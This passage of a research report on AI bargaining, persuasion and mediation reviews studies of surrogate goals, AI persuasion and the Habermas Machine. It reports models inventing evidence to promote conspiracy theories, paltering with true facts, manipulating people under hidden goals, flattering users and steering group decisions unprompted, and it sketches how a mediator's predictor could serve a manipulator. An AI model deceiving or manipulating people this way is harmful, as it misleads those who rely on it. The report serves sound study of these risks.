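The gain from daring against someone who swerves has fallen from 2 points to 1, and the loss when both players dare has fallen from 10 points to 5. The loss is still five times the gain, so the players' incentives haven't changed. If both choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, each dares one time in six in both games.

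To carry this out, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices, and then do what a contract prescribes for that combination. The extra value comes from the second player conceding completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, and which the second player would never choose alone. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the contract makes the second player concede and the first give the second 3 points, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

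An outsider can help when the game has no such spare value. In a version without the option to concede, the players lose 18 points in total if they crash and gain 6 in total otherwise. They can agree never to crash, and to pay an investor the 24 points they save whenever both write "dare". This leaves them as badly off as a crash would, so their incentives stay the same, but the investor receives the points that a crash would have destroyed. If each player dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the investor should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or two thirds of a point, for this right, which the players share.

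AI agents could use a related method called a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2016. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob is unharmed.

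Oesterheld and colleagues tested in 101 scenarios whether language models could respond to threats to burn money in the same way as ordinary threats. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning a model or splitting the task into three prompts. The first prompt checks for a threat to burn money, the second translates it into an ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response to the translation without mentioning the burning. This three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The experiments don't show that a real Alice would believe Bob's agent has the new goal, and if she doesn't believe this, she will have no reason to threaten that goal.

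These methods are attractive for mediation because nobody has to reveal or agree on what they expect the other side to do. But the players may disagree about which of several possible improvements to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between players make improvements available in many more games but tend to make this disagreement harder to resolve. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes that AI agents submit programs that negotiate as usual and, if their demands are incompatible, renegotiate to an outcome better for both.

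None of this makes bargaining fairer. A surrogate goal saves Bob from the attack advertisements, but Alice can still force him out of the market. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage when threats fail, but they don't make a party with overwhelming power any less able to make threats that succeed.

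## Persuading people of true and false things

Persuasion works by changing what people believe rather than by threatening harm if they refuse, so even an AI system with no power over anyone could use it to get its way. A mediator has to persuade people too. If true claims persuade people much better than false ones, an honest mediator has an advantage over a dishonest one, and skill at persuasion is less of a worry.

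### Why conversational AI persuades

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and each model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

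Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two techniques that rely on understanding the listener did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which asks about the listener's experiences and responds to them.

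Personalizing the models' arguments added only about 0.4 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5, even when the models had details such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. The number of checkable claims mattered more. Across the strategies, each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

This fits the MindGames result, where o3 persuaded people by telling them many facts while asking them almost nothing. But someone's age and politics reveal much less than what they tell a mediator in confidence, so knowing about Ruth's house payment might add more than 0.4 points.

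In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to prepare. The AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

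When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about contracts, because a dishonest mediator needs Ruth to believe a false claim only until she signs.

### How persuasion training affects accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. The researchers had validated the software against professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

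Training had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, a second AI model that predicted how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

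The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. This suggests inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech meant to influence people without regard for whether it is true, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies this definition to language models.

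The test with made-up information was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it can't show how much more persuasive a model would be if it lied freely.

People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims, with a correlation of 0.05. If listeners can't tell, whoever builds or runs the system has to keep it accurate.

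### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

To compare true and false persuasion directly, researchers need the same model to argue both sides of a question that has a right answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75. A model then argued either for the theory or against it, and participants rated it again. Fact-checking software judged 91% of the theories false, so promoting one nearly always meant misleading the participant.

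The first three experiments used GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers used a version with its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. In the second, they used the standard version with the same permission. In the third, they instructed the standard version to always use accurate and truthful arguments (a "truth constraint").

| Version of GPT-4o | Promoting raised belief by | Debunking lowered belief by | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
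|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the difference between promoting and debunking was not statistically significant. The standard model's safeguards had almost no effect, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one.

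The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, debunking shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting did so for only 7%. People also accepted corrections. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than before the first conversation. But the correction came immediately and the second AI had the full transcript, which a victim of real manipulation would rarely have.

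### Why the truth constraint worked

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate left debunking nearly intact but removed more than half the effect of promoting. This happened for two reasons.

The first is that the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote it. Often it began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

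Second, even when it did try, its arguments had only 64% of the effect of those from the standard model that was allowed to invent evidence.

A rough calculation shows how much each contributed. If x is the average rise in belief when the model complied, then 0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.6, which gives an x of about 7.9. So without the refusals, the constraint would have reduced the effect of promoting from 11.9 points to about 7.9, and the refusals took it the rest of the way to 4.6. Weaker arguments therefore account for slightly more than half of the drop. (This assumes that the model would have been equally persuasive in the conversations where it refused.)

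The two causes would not apply equally to other models and topics. Refusals depend on how developers train the model, while how weak the arguments are depends on the topic, because a false theory has fewer true facts in its favour. If both sides of a question have plenty of true facts in their favour, a truth constraint might have little effect.

The evidence from this experiment is also less firm than the evidence from the other three, because the experiment wasn't registered in advance. Among conversations in which the model would have complied with either instruction, promoting was still 3.1 points less effective than debunking, but the margin of error ran from 0.1 to 6.1.

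### Misleading people with accurate claims

Even with the truth constraint, GPT-4o could make people believe false theories. This was probably due in part to false claims that got past the constraint, but most of its claims had been accurate even when it was free to lie. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

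They attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model could support the theory that aircraft spray chemicals to control people by pointing out that governments have seeded clouds to make rain. That is true, and it makes the theory sound more plausible than it is. A fact-checker checking the conversation claim by claim would find nothing wrong with it.

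Models also slant true facts without being told to mislead anyone. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested twelve model configurations on 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario had three facts in favour and three against. The models summarised the facts twice, once as a neutral adviser and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up.

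The models rarely left out unfavourable facts when they had a goal. GPT-5.4, for instance, covered the two sides as evenly as when it was neutral. But it put favourable facts first slightly more often, and its wording leaned towards the institution. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every fact is presented to favour the goal, its wording moved by 0.20. DeepSeek v4's wording moved by 0.30 when it reasoned first. A typical change would be to describe a cost of up to $8,900 as "just" $8,900.

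Giannouris and colleagues didn't test whether these summaries changed anyone's decision, and the shifts are fairly small. But their results do show that checking for omissions and false statements isn't enough. In a negotiation, statements about the future leave even more room to mislead someone without saying anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies kinds of deception by language models, includes promises that can technically be kept but imply more than they deliver. If Ruth asks when Omar will pay, a mediator might answer that he is keen to move quickly. She could take this as a commitment to pay before her house payment is due, though Omar hasn't promised that.

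### Newer models, and what people would share

For the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four models that were among the most capable at the time. All had their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, they behaved very differently:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
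| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, so people believed it less afterward. This shows that a highly capable model can resist an instruction to mislead people, but the result reflects the model's propensity to mislead, and its capability to do so could still be high.

The other three models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had. Of the three, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is another sign that a persuader can succeed without lying constantly.

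The fourth experiment also measured what people would tell others. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. On this measure, debunking had a much larger effect than promoting. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2. Promoting a theory increased the share who would post in its favour by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

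Debunking had the larger effect on sharing even among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. The posts were only an exercise, because getting people to publish conspiracy theories would have been unethical.

If this explanation is right, confidential mediation removes a useful safeguard. Ruth talks to the mediator alone and may never have to defend its claims to anyone else. She would be safer if she had to explain to a friend or a lawyer why she was accepting $205,000 before she signed.

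### Whether manipulative tactics work

A model can also manipulate people without making false claims, by frightening them or making them feel guilty. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made decisions in one of three domains:

- In public policy, they said how far they supported a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition.
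- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum of money between a stable fund and a risky one.
- In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second group's model had the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The third group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

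In the public policy conversations, another AI model checked the responses for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and turning people against another group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the responses from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of those from the model told not to deceive, even though that model wasn't asked to use them.

The following table shows how many people changed sides after initially leaning against the option that the model or the cards favoured.

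| | Told to manipulate | Told not to deceive | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In public policy and finance, both models changed far more minds than the cards did, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. In public policy, one model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other but had about the same success. In health, the model told to manipulate did better than both the other model and the cards, and the other model did no better than the cards.

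Akbulut and colleagues also measured whether people became more convinced of a view they already held, whether they would take a further step such as signing a petition, and whether they would back their decision with some of their own bonus payment. Four measures in three domains gave twelve comparisons between the two models. The model told to manipulate did significantly better in three, all measuring beliefs rather than actions. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two.

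The researchers conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well it changes minds. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people or raised doubts about sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both the tactic and its failure.

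The counts of tactics are also rough. The AI model that counted them was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on harder ones. And the researchers counted tactics only in public policy, so we can't tell from the study whether manipulation was more frequent in health, where it seems to have worked.

Anyone testing a mediator therefore has to measure its tactics and results separately. A mediator could be very good at steering people while rarely pressuring them, and frequent pressure is wrong even if it fails.

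### Why honesty protects less where the truth is disputed

Honesty separates good persuasion from bad fairly well when someone is trying to spread a falsehood. Requiring the models to tell the truth barely reduced the debunker's effect but cut the promoter's by more than half. The finance results suggest that honesty is a much weaker test when neither side is simply wrong. True facts support both the stable fund and the risky one, so the model told not to deceive could still push people towards whichever fund it had been assigned, and it changed nearly as many minds as the model told to manipulate.

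Most negotiations are more like choosing a fund than like judging a conspiracy theory. Suppose a mediator wants Ruth to accept $205,000. It can tell her that her house payment is due next month, that banks are sometimes slow, that a long dispute could cost her a lot in legal fees, and that $205,000 is better for her than no sale. All of this may be true, but it leaves out that Omar might pay much more. Neither of the two causes that weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories would help Ruth, because the mediator has plenty of accurate arguments and isn't being asked to promote a false theory, which it might refuse to do.

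Honest persuasion may also be weaker when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each time, debunking lowered belief in the conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence than in debates about older theories and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions. The researchers didn't test a model that promoted the theories, but a model free to invent evidence would not have been limited by the lack of facts.

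Many of the important facts in a negotiation are private. Costello and colleagues could check claims about conspiracy theories online, but nobody can look up the most that Omar would pay. A mediator that knows his limit can obey a truth constraint, but Ruth can't check whether it has. Other claims are predictions, for example that Omar will walk away if she asks for more. If she accepts the offer, no one will find out whether the prediction was right.

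People seem to depend heavily on learning the correct answers to tell whether an AI adviser is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser was at least as persuasive as the always-right one, at 48% compared with 38%. Arguing for the correct answer made an adviser more persuasive only when people had initially been very confident in their own answer.

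Like the participants who got no feedback, Ruth can't learn from one bad deal to distrust the mediator in the next, because Omar's limit stays confidential after the sale.

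## How AI mediators work and what they achieve

Much of the recent work on AI mediators starts from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his theory of democratic debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024). Like the bakery's mediator, it deals with each person privately before proposing something to everyone, and nearly every step gives it something a manipulator would want.

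### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A group, usually of five people, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averages 65 words and usually includes reasons. The machine receives these texts. A manipulator could search the same material for reasons that are mistaken or half-hearted and target those.

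A language model then writes sixteen candidate statements that might express the group's common ground. Tessler and colleagues had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly. This step determines what the group can vote on, though it gives the model no new information about the participants. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay by Tessler and colleagues, the system avoids exact duplicates but does nothing else to keep the candidates diverse. An operator who favoured one outcome could have the model write sixteen statements that all lean towards it.

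Next, a second and much smaller model predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, going by what that person wrote. It gives every statement a score r for every person. The chance that someone prefers statement A to statement B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points an 88% chance. Tessler and colleagues fitted the scores to rankings by real participants. At this step the machine has an estimate of what each person can be brought to endorse.

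The machine turns the scores into a predicted ranking for each person, then holds a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Suppose three of the five people favour a compromise, and the list contains three almost identical versions of it. If only first choices counted, each version might get one vote and lose to a rival that the other two people prefer. In a pairwise count, every version beats the rival by three to two. The count also shows whose approval a statement does and doesn't need, which would help anyone trying to put together a bare majority.

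In the experiments, the machine repeated this process to produce several statements, and the participants ranked them in a real vote. Each person then wrote a private critique of the winner. The machine can learn from a critique what keeps that person from agreeing. An honest mediator would use this to change the proposal, but a dishonest one could change only the wording that people had objected to.

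Finally, the machine writes revised statements based on the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The participants rank these too, and choose between the first winner and the new one. They also state their position on each question before and after the session. Anyone who kept these records could learn which wordings change which people's minds.

### What the predictor could do for a manipulator

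The model that predicts endorsement is the clearest example of a dual-use part. Hackenburg and colleagues' system for political persuasion has almost the same design, but its second model predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. An engineer could turn one system into the other by changing what that model learns to predict.

A manipulator might not even need to retrain the predictor. Someone who wanted to keep the voting age at 18 could generate a thousand statements recommending this, use the predictor to find the one the group would most readily endorse, and show people a few close variants. Participants would still vote and write critiques, but they would be choosing between versions of the same recommendation.

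The predictor also seems to be what makes the machine a good mediator. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that removing parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, cites the paper's supplement, which found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model given only a prompt, predicted people's rankings less well than the small predictor. The small model's advantage came from training on real people's preferences, and the team has published that data.

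This comes close to the second meaning of "the same skill", in which one mechanism does both jobs. Removing the predictor for safety would also remove much of the mediator. But Tessler and colleagues didn't test how well their predictor would help a manipulator, and people may endorse a statement without changing what they do.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs with brief training, and neither they nor the machine had a round of critiques. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.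 Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

So the machine is somewhat better than an amateur and much faster, taking seconds instead of minutes. The critiques also helped, as groups chose the revised statement over the first one about two times in three. A further experiment showed that they weren't merely rewarding their own extra effort, because they ranked revisions higher when the machine was given their critiques than when it wasn't.

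Discussion through the machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split counts as 60 points. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves it by 40 points, so the average effect is roughly equal to one person in every five groups joining the majority. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, without a mediator, agreement didn't change.

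Opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that any well-made statement of common ground can have this effect, whether a person or an AI writes it. At an event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Tessler called the shifts in opinion small but significant and said that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether a mediator that aims for approval favours the majority. They used software to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then worked out how much weight each side's opinions had in the statements. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Its opinions got a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because people in the minority had more to object to. People's own views still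 drifted towards the majority overall, with the majority growing in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Many groups discussed the same nine questions, and on some of these they moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. One possible reason for the shared shifts is that the mediator pushed the groups that way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether more people moved to one side when the statements leaned further toward it. The link was positive but not statistically significant, and there were too few data to rule out a modest effect.

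### From written statements to live discussion

The Habermas Machine's participants never talk to each other, but another Google DeepMind study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), put AI facilitators into live text discussions. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money between three charities. The 879 participants' decisions determined how the researchers shared out a real $7,200.

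The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but people preferred having one. The most common reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but by the researchers' measures, the participants' shares of the conversation stayed as unequal as before.

The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, though their job was to help the group agree, not to favour a cause. People reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where this steering occurred. Parisi and colleagues found the steering in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it replicates, a mediator can steer people without being told to, and asking them how satisfied they are won't detect it.

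The participants in both of these studies were strangers with no power over each other. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI reworded the junior's messages and passed them on, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, partly because the others discounted the messages as machine-made. Juniors did better when the AI made its own counterarguments. The final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions, including the one without an AI, so getting the juniors' views heard apparently didn't give them more influence.

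Other researchers want to extend the approach to much larger groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes a hypothetical deliberation among 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI finds common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters, so that people can check the statement at every level. According to the essay, seeking approval from so many people at once could produce bland statements with little substance.

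Mediation is also limited by the time people have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A representative would need to know more about its owner than a 65-word opinion provides, and that information would be more useful to a manipulator. Participants can also attack the mediator. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies how people can write their contributions to shift the group's statement towards their own view.

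### Mediating a quarrel

Unlike a disagreement about the voting age, a dispute over money between a buyer and a seller can't be left open, so they have to settle it or walk away. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) sets up such a dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one, while the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they argue about a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

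The sellers were 164 people, who first divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered to them. GPT-4o played every buyer, because the researchers wanted buyers angry enough to need a mediator. Some pairs had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had an AI mediator. In the pairs with an AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each message and rated how much the dispute needed an intervention, from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote an intervention.

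The points show how a mediator can create value. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. The average seller gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to having that review removed. If they agree on half a refund and the review stays, the buyer gets about 43 points from these two issues and the seller about 19. If the seller instead gives a full refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller 30, so both are better off.

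The AI suggested such trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, while the human mediators did so at 7% of theirs. When the two sides' priorities differed widely, sellers earned significantly more points with the AI than with a human mediator. The two sides' combined points were also higher with the AI, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The AI also seemed to calm people. The share of negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before it spoke to 0.18 afterwards, with no significant fall under human mediators. But another language model measured the emotions, and it agreed with human raters moderately well about anger and hardly at all about fear or sadness, which also counted towards the score. Calming someone also doesn't always help them, since anger can keep a person from accepting a bad deal.

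None of this clearly produced more agreements. Talks broke down in 47% of cases with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were beginners, so the study can't show how the AI would compare with a professional.

Both kinds of mediator could see each side's points. The AI therefore didn't have to find out what the parties wanted, which o3 did badly in MindGames. A dishonest mediator with the same information would know which sellers would give a full refund to protect their reputation.

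### Preparing one side for a negotiation

Mediators often get this information by talking to each party alone before the parties meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) automated these conversations and compared their system with professional mediators. The participants were students preparing to discuss chores, guests and quiet hours with two fictional roommates.

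The system used GPT-4o in four roles. The first talked to the student. The second estimated eleven things about the student, including priorities, emotional state and whether the student was inclined to cooperate or compete. The third approved or rejected each message before the student saw it, and the fourth wrote a report for the human mediator who would run the joint session.

In the first study, with 38 students, the system was better than the professionals at estimating what the students cared about. Its typical error was 0.61, 36% lower than the professionals' 0.95. Students gained trust in both kinds of mediator and became more confident of a good outcome. The samples are small and cover only one mild conflict, but an AI that can read people more accurately than a professional after ten minutes of conversation has an important part of a manipulator's skill. An unscrupulous mediator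 could use the report it writes to learn who will give way on which issues.

The AI's weakness was that it flattered students, affirming what they said in 37% of its messages, about twice as often as the professionals did. Students who talked to the AI came away treating the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a professional treated them as less important. Reassuring people that their demands are reasonable may therefore make their dispute harder to resolve. The system's message checker rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each compliment was harmless by itself.

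Bergen and Kraus then told the system to question vague answers and ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. In a second study with 22 students, affirmations fell to 17% of messages, slightly below the professionals' rate. Students still gained confidence in negotiating, but their gain in trust was no longer statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus didn't report whether these students had become more flexible. The result suggests that pleasing people can conflict with helping them, and that a mediator trained on user ratings would tend to choose pleasing them.

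The system was also instructed not to mention in its introduction that it was an AI, though it had to disclose this if asked. This is an odd choice for a system that depends on people's trust.

### When a mediator should step in

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators that have to work out what people want. The researchers' software found real public conflicts in eight fields, from consumer disputes to international ones, and turned them into role-plays between language models. The researchers kept only the 40 scenarios in which the parties failed all three attempts to agree without a mediator. The mediator could see the background and the conversation but not anyone's priorities, and after every message it had to choose whether to speak.

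The main measure was how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removed. If S is the level of agreement at the end, from 0 to 1, then

gain = (S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without).

If agreement would have reached 0.4 without a mediator and reaches 0.6 with one, the gain is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4 mini, averaged a gain of 34%, and the worst averaged 16%. The average gain was 41% in disputes over purchases but 17% in disputes inside organisations. Since most earlier tests used purchase disputes, they probably overstated how well AI mediators perform.

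Some models mediated poorly even though they noticed trouble quickly. Yun and colleagues scored mediators' timeliness out of 100, based on how soon they spoke after agreement dropped. The two highest-scoring models, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B, both got about 85, yet they were among the three with the smallest gains. They spoke often but said little that helped. In purchase disputes, the parties ended up further apart with Qwen3-30B than with no mediator.

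Adapting to the people involved was the harder skill. To find out where each mediator failed, the researchers changed one feature of the disputes at a time:

- Performance fell most when the parties were fiercely competitive or when they kept giving way. A party that gives way on everything may reveal little about what it wants.
- Every mediator did worse when both parties were quick to anger.
- Adding a third party hurt some models far more than others, including GPT-5.4 mini, which had the best overall score.
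- Cultural differences had a smaller effect, but scores declined as the parties' values moved further from American ones.

The best time to intervene also varied. Early interventions worked best with angry or stubborn parties, before positions hardened. Later ones worked better when there were three parties or a long history, because by then a summary was useful. The better mediators followed this pattern more closely. *ProMediate* (2025), an earlier test that *SoCRATES* builds on, found that socially skilled mediators do not always bring the parties closer to agreement.

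Together with the jersey quarrel, this suggests that AI mediators are better at proposing exchanges than at finding out what people want and adjusting to how they behave. The comparison is rough, since *SoCRATES* kept only disputes that the parties had failed to settle without help. It also tested small or open models, and stronger ones would probably do better. Its score measures only agreement, so a mediator that bullied one side into giving up could score well.

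### Whether people trust the machine for good reasons

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements, and so think it is more objective than it is.

Such a choice can matter a lot. Suppose five people would rate two statements as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7.

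| | Three people | Two people | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 each | 1 each | 20 | 1 |
| Statement B | 5 each | 5 each | 25 | 5 |

The Habermas Machine's voting rule picks A, because three of the five prefer it. A rule that adds up the ratings picks B, and so does one that protects the least satisfied person. The designers used rankings because people can exaggerate their ratings to get their way. But someone who hears only that the machine "finds common ground" wouldn't guess that it could select a statement that two people in five detest.

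Tessler and colleagues can reply that participants knew an algorithm had written the statements, that everyone's predicted vote counted equally, and that the critiques gave more weight to dissenters. In a later essay, they also suggest showing people the machine's predictions about them so that they can correct its mistakes. This would help with accidental errors, but it wouldn't reveal a biased list of candidate statements, because every prediction about those statements could be accurate.

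Parisi and colleagues' results support the objection, since people's trust didn't help them notice the steering. Distrust may be no better informed. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI was involved, though they hadn't seen anything an AI had produced. People seem to judge these systems largely by what they already think of AI, so a mediator's popularity is weak evidence of its neutrality.

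### Agreement without deliberation

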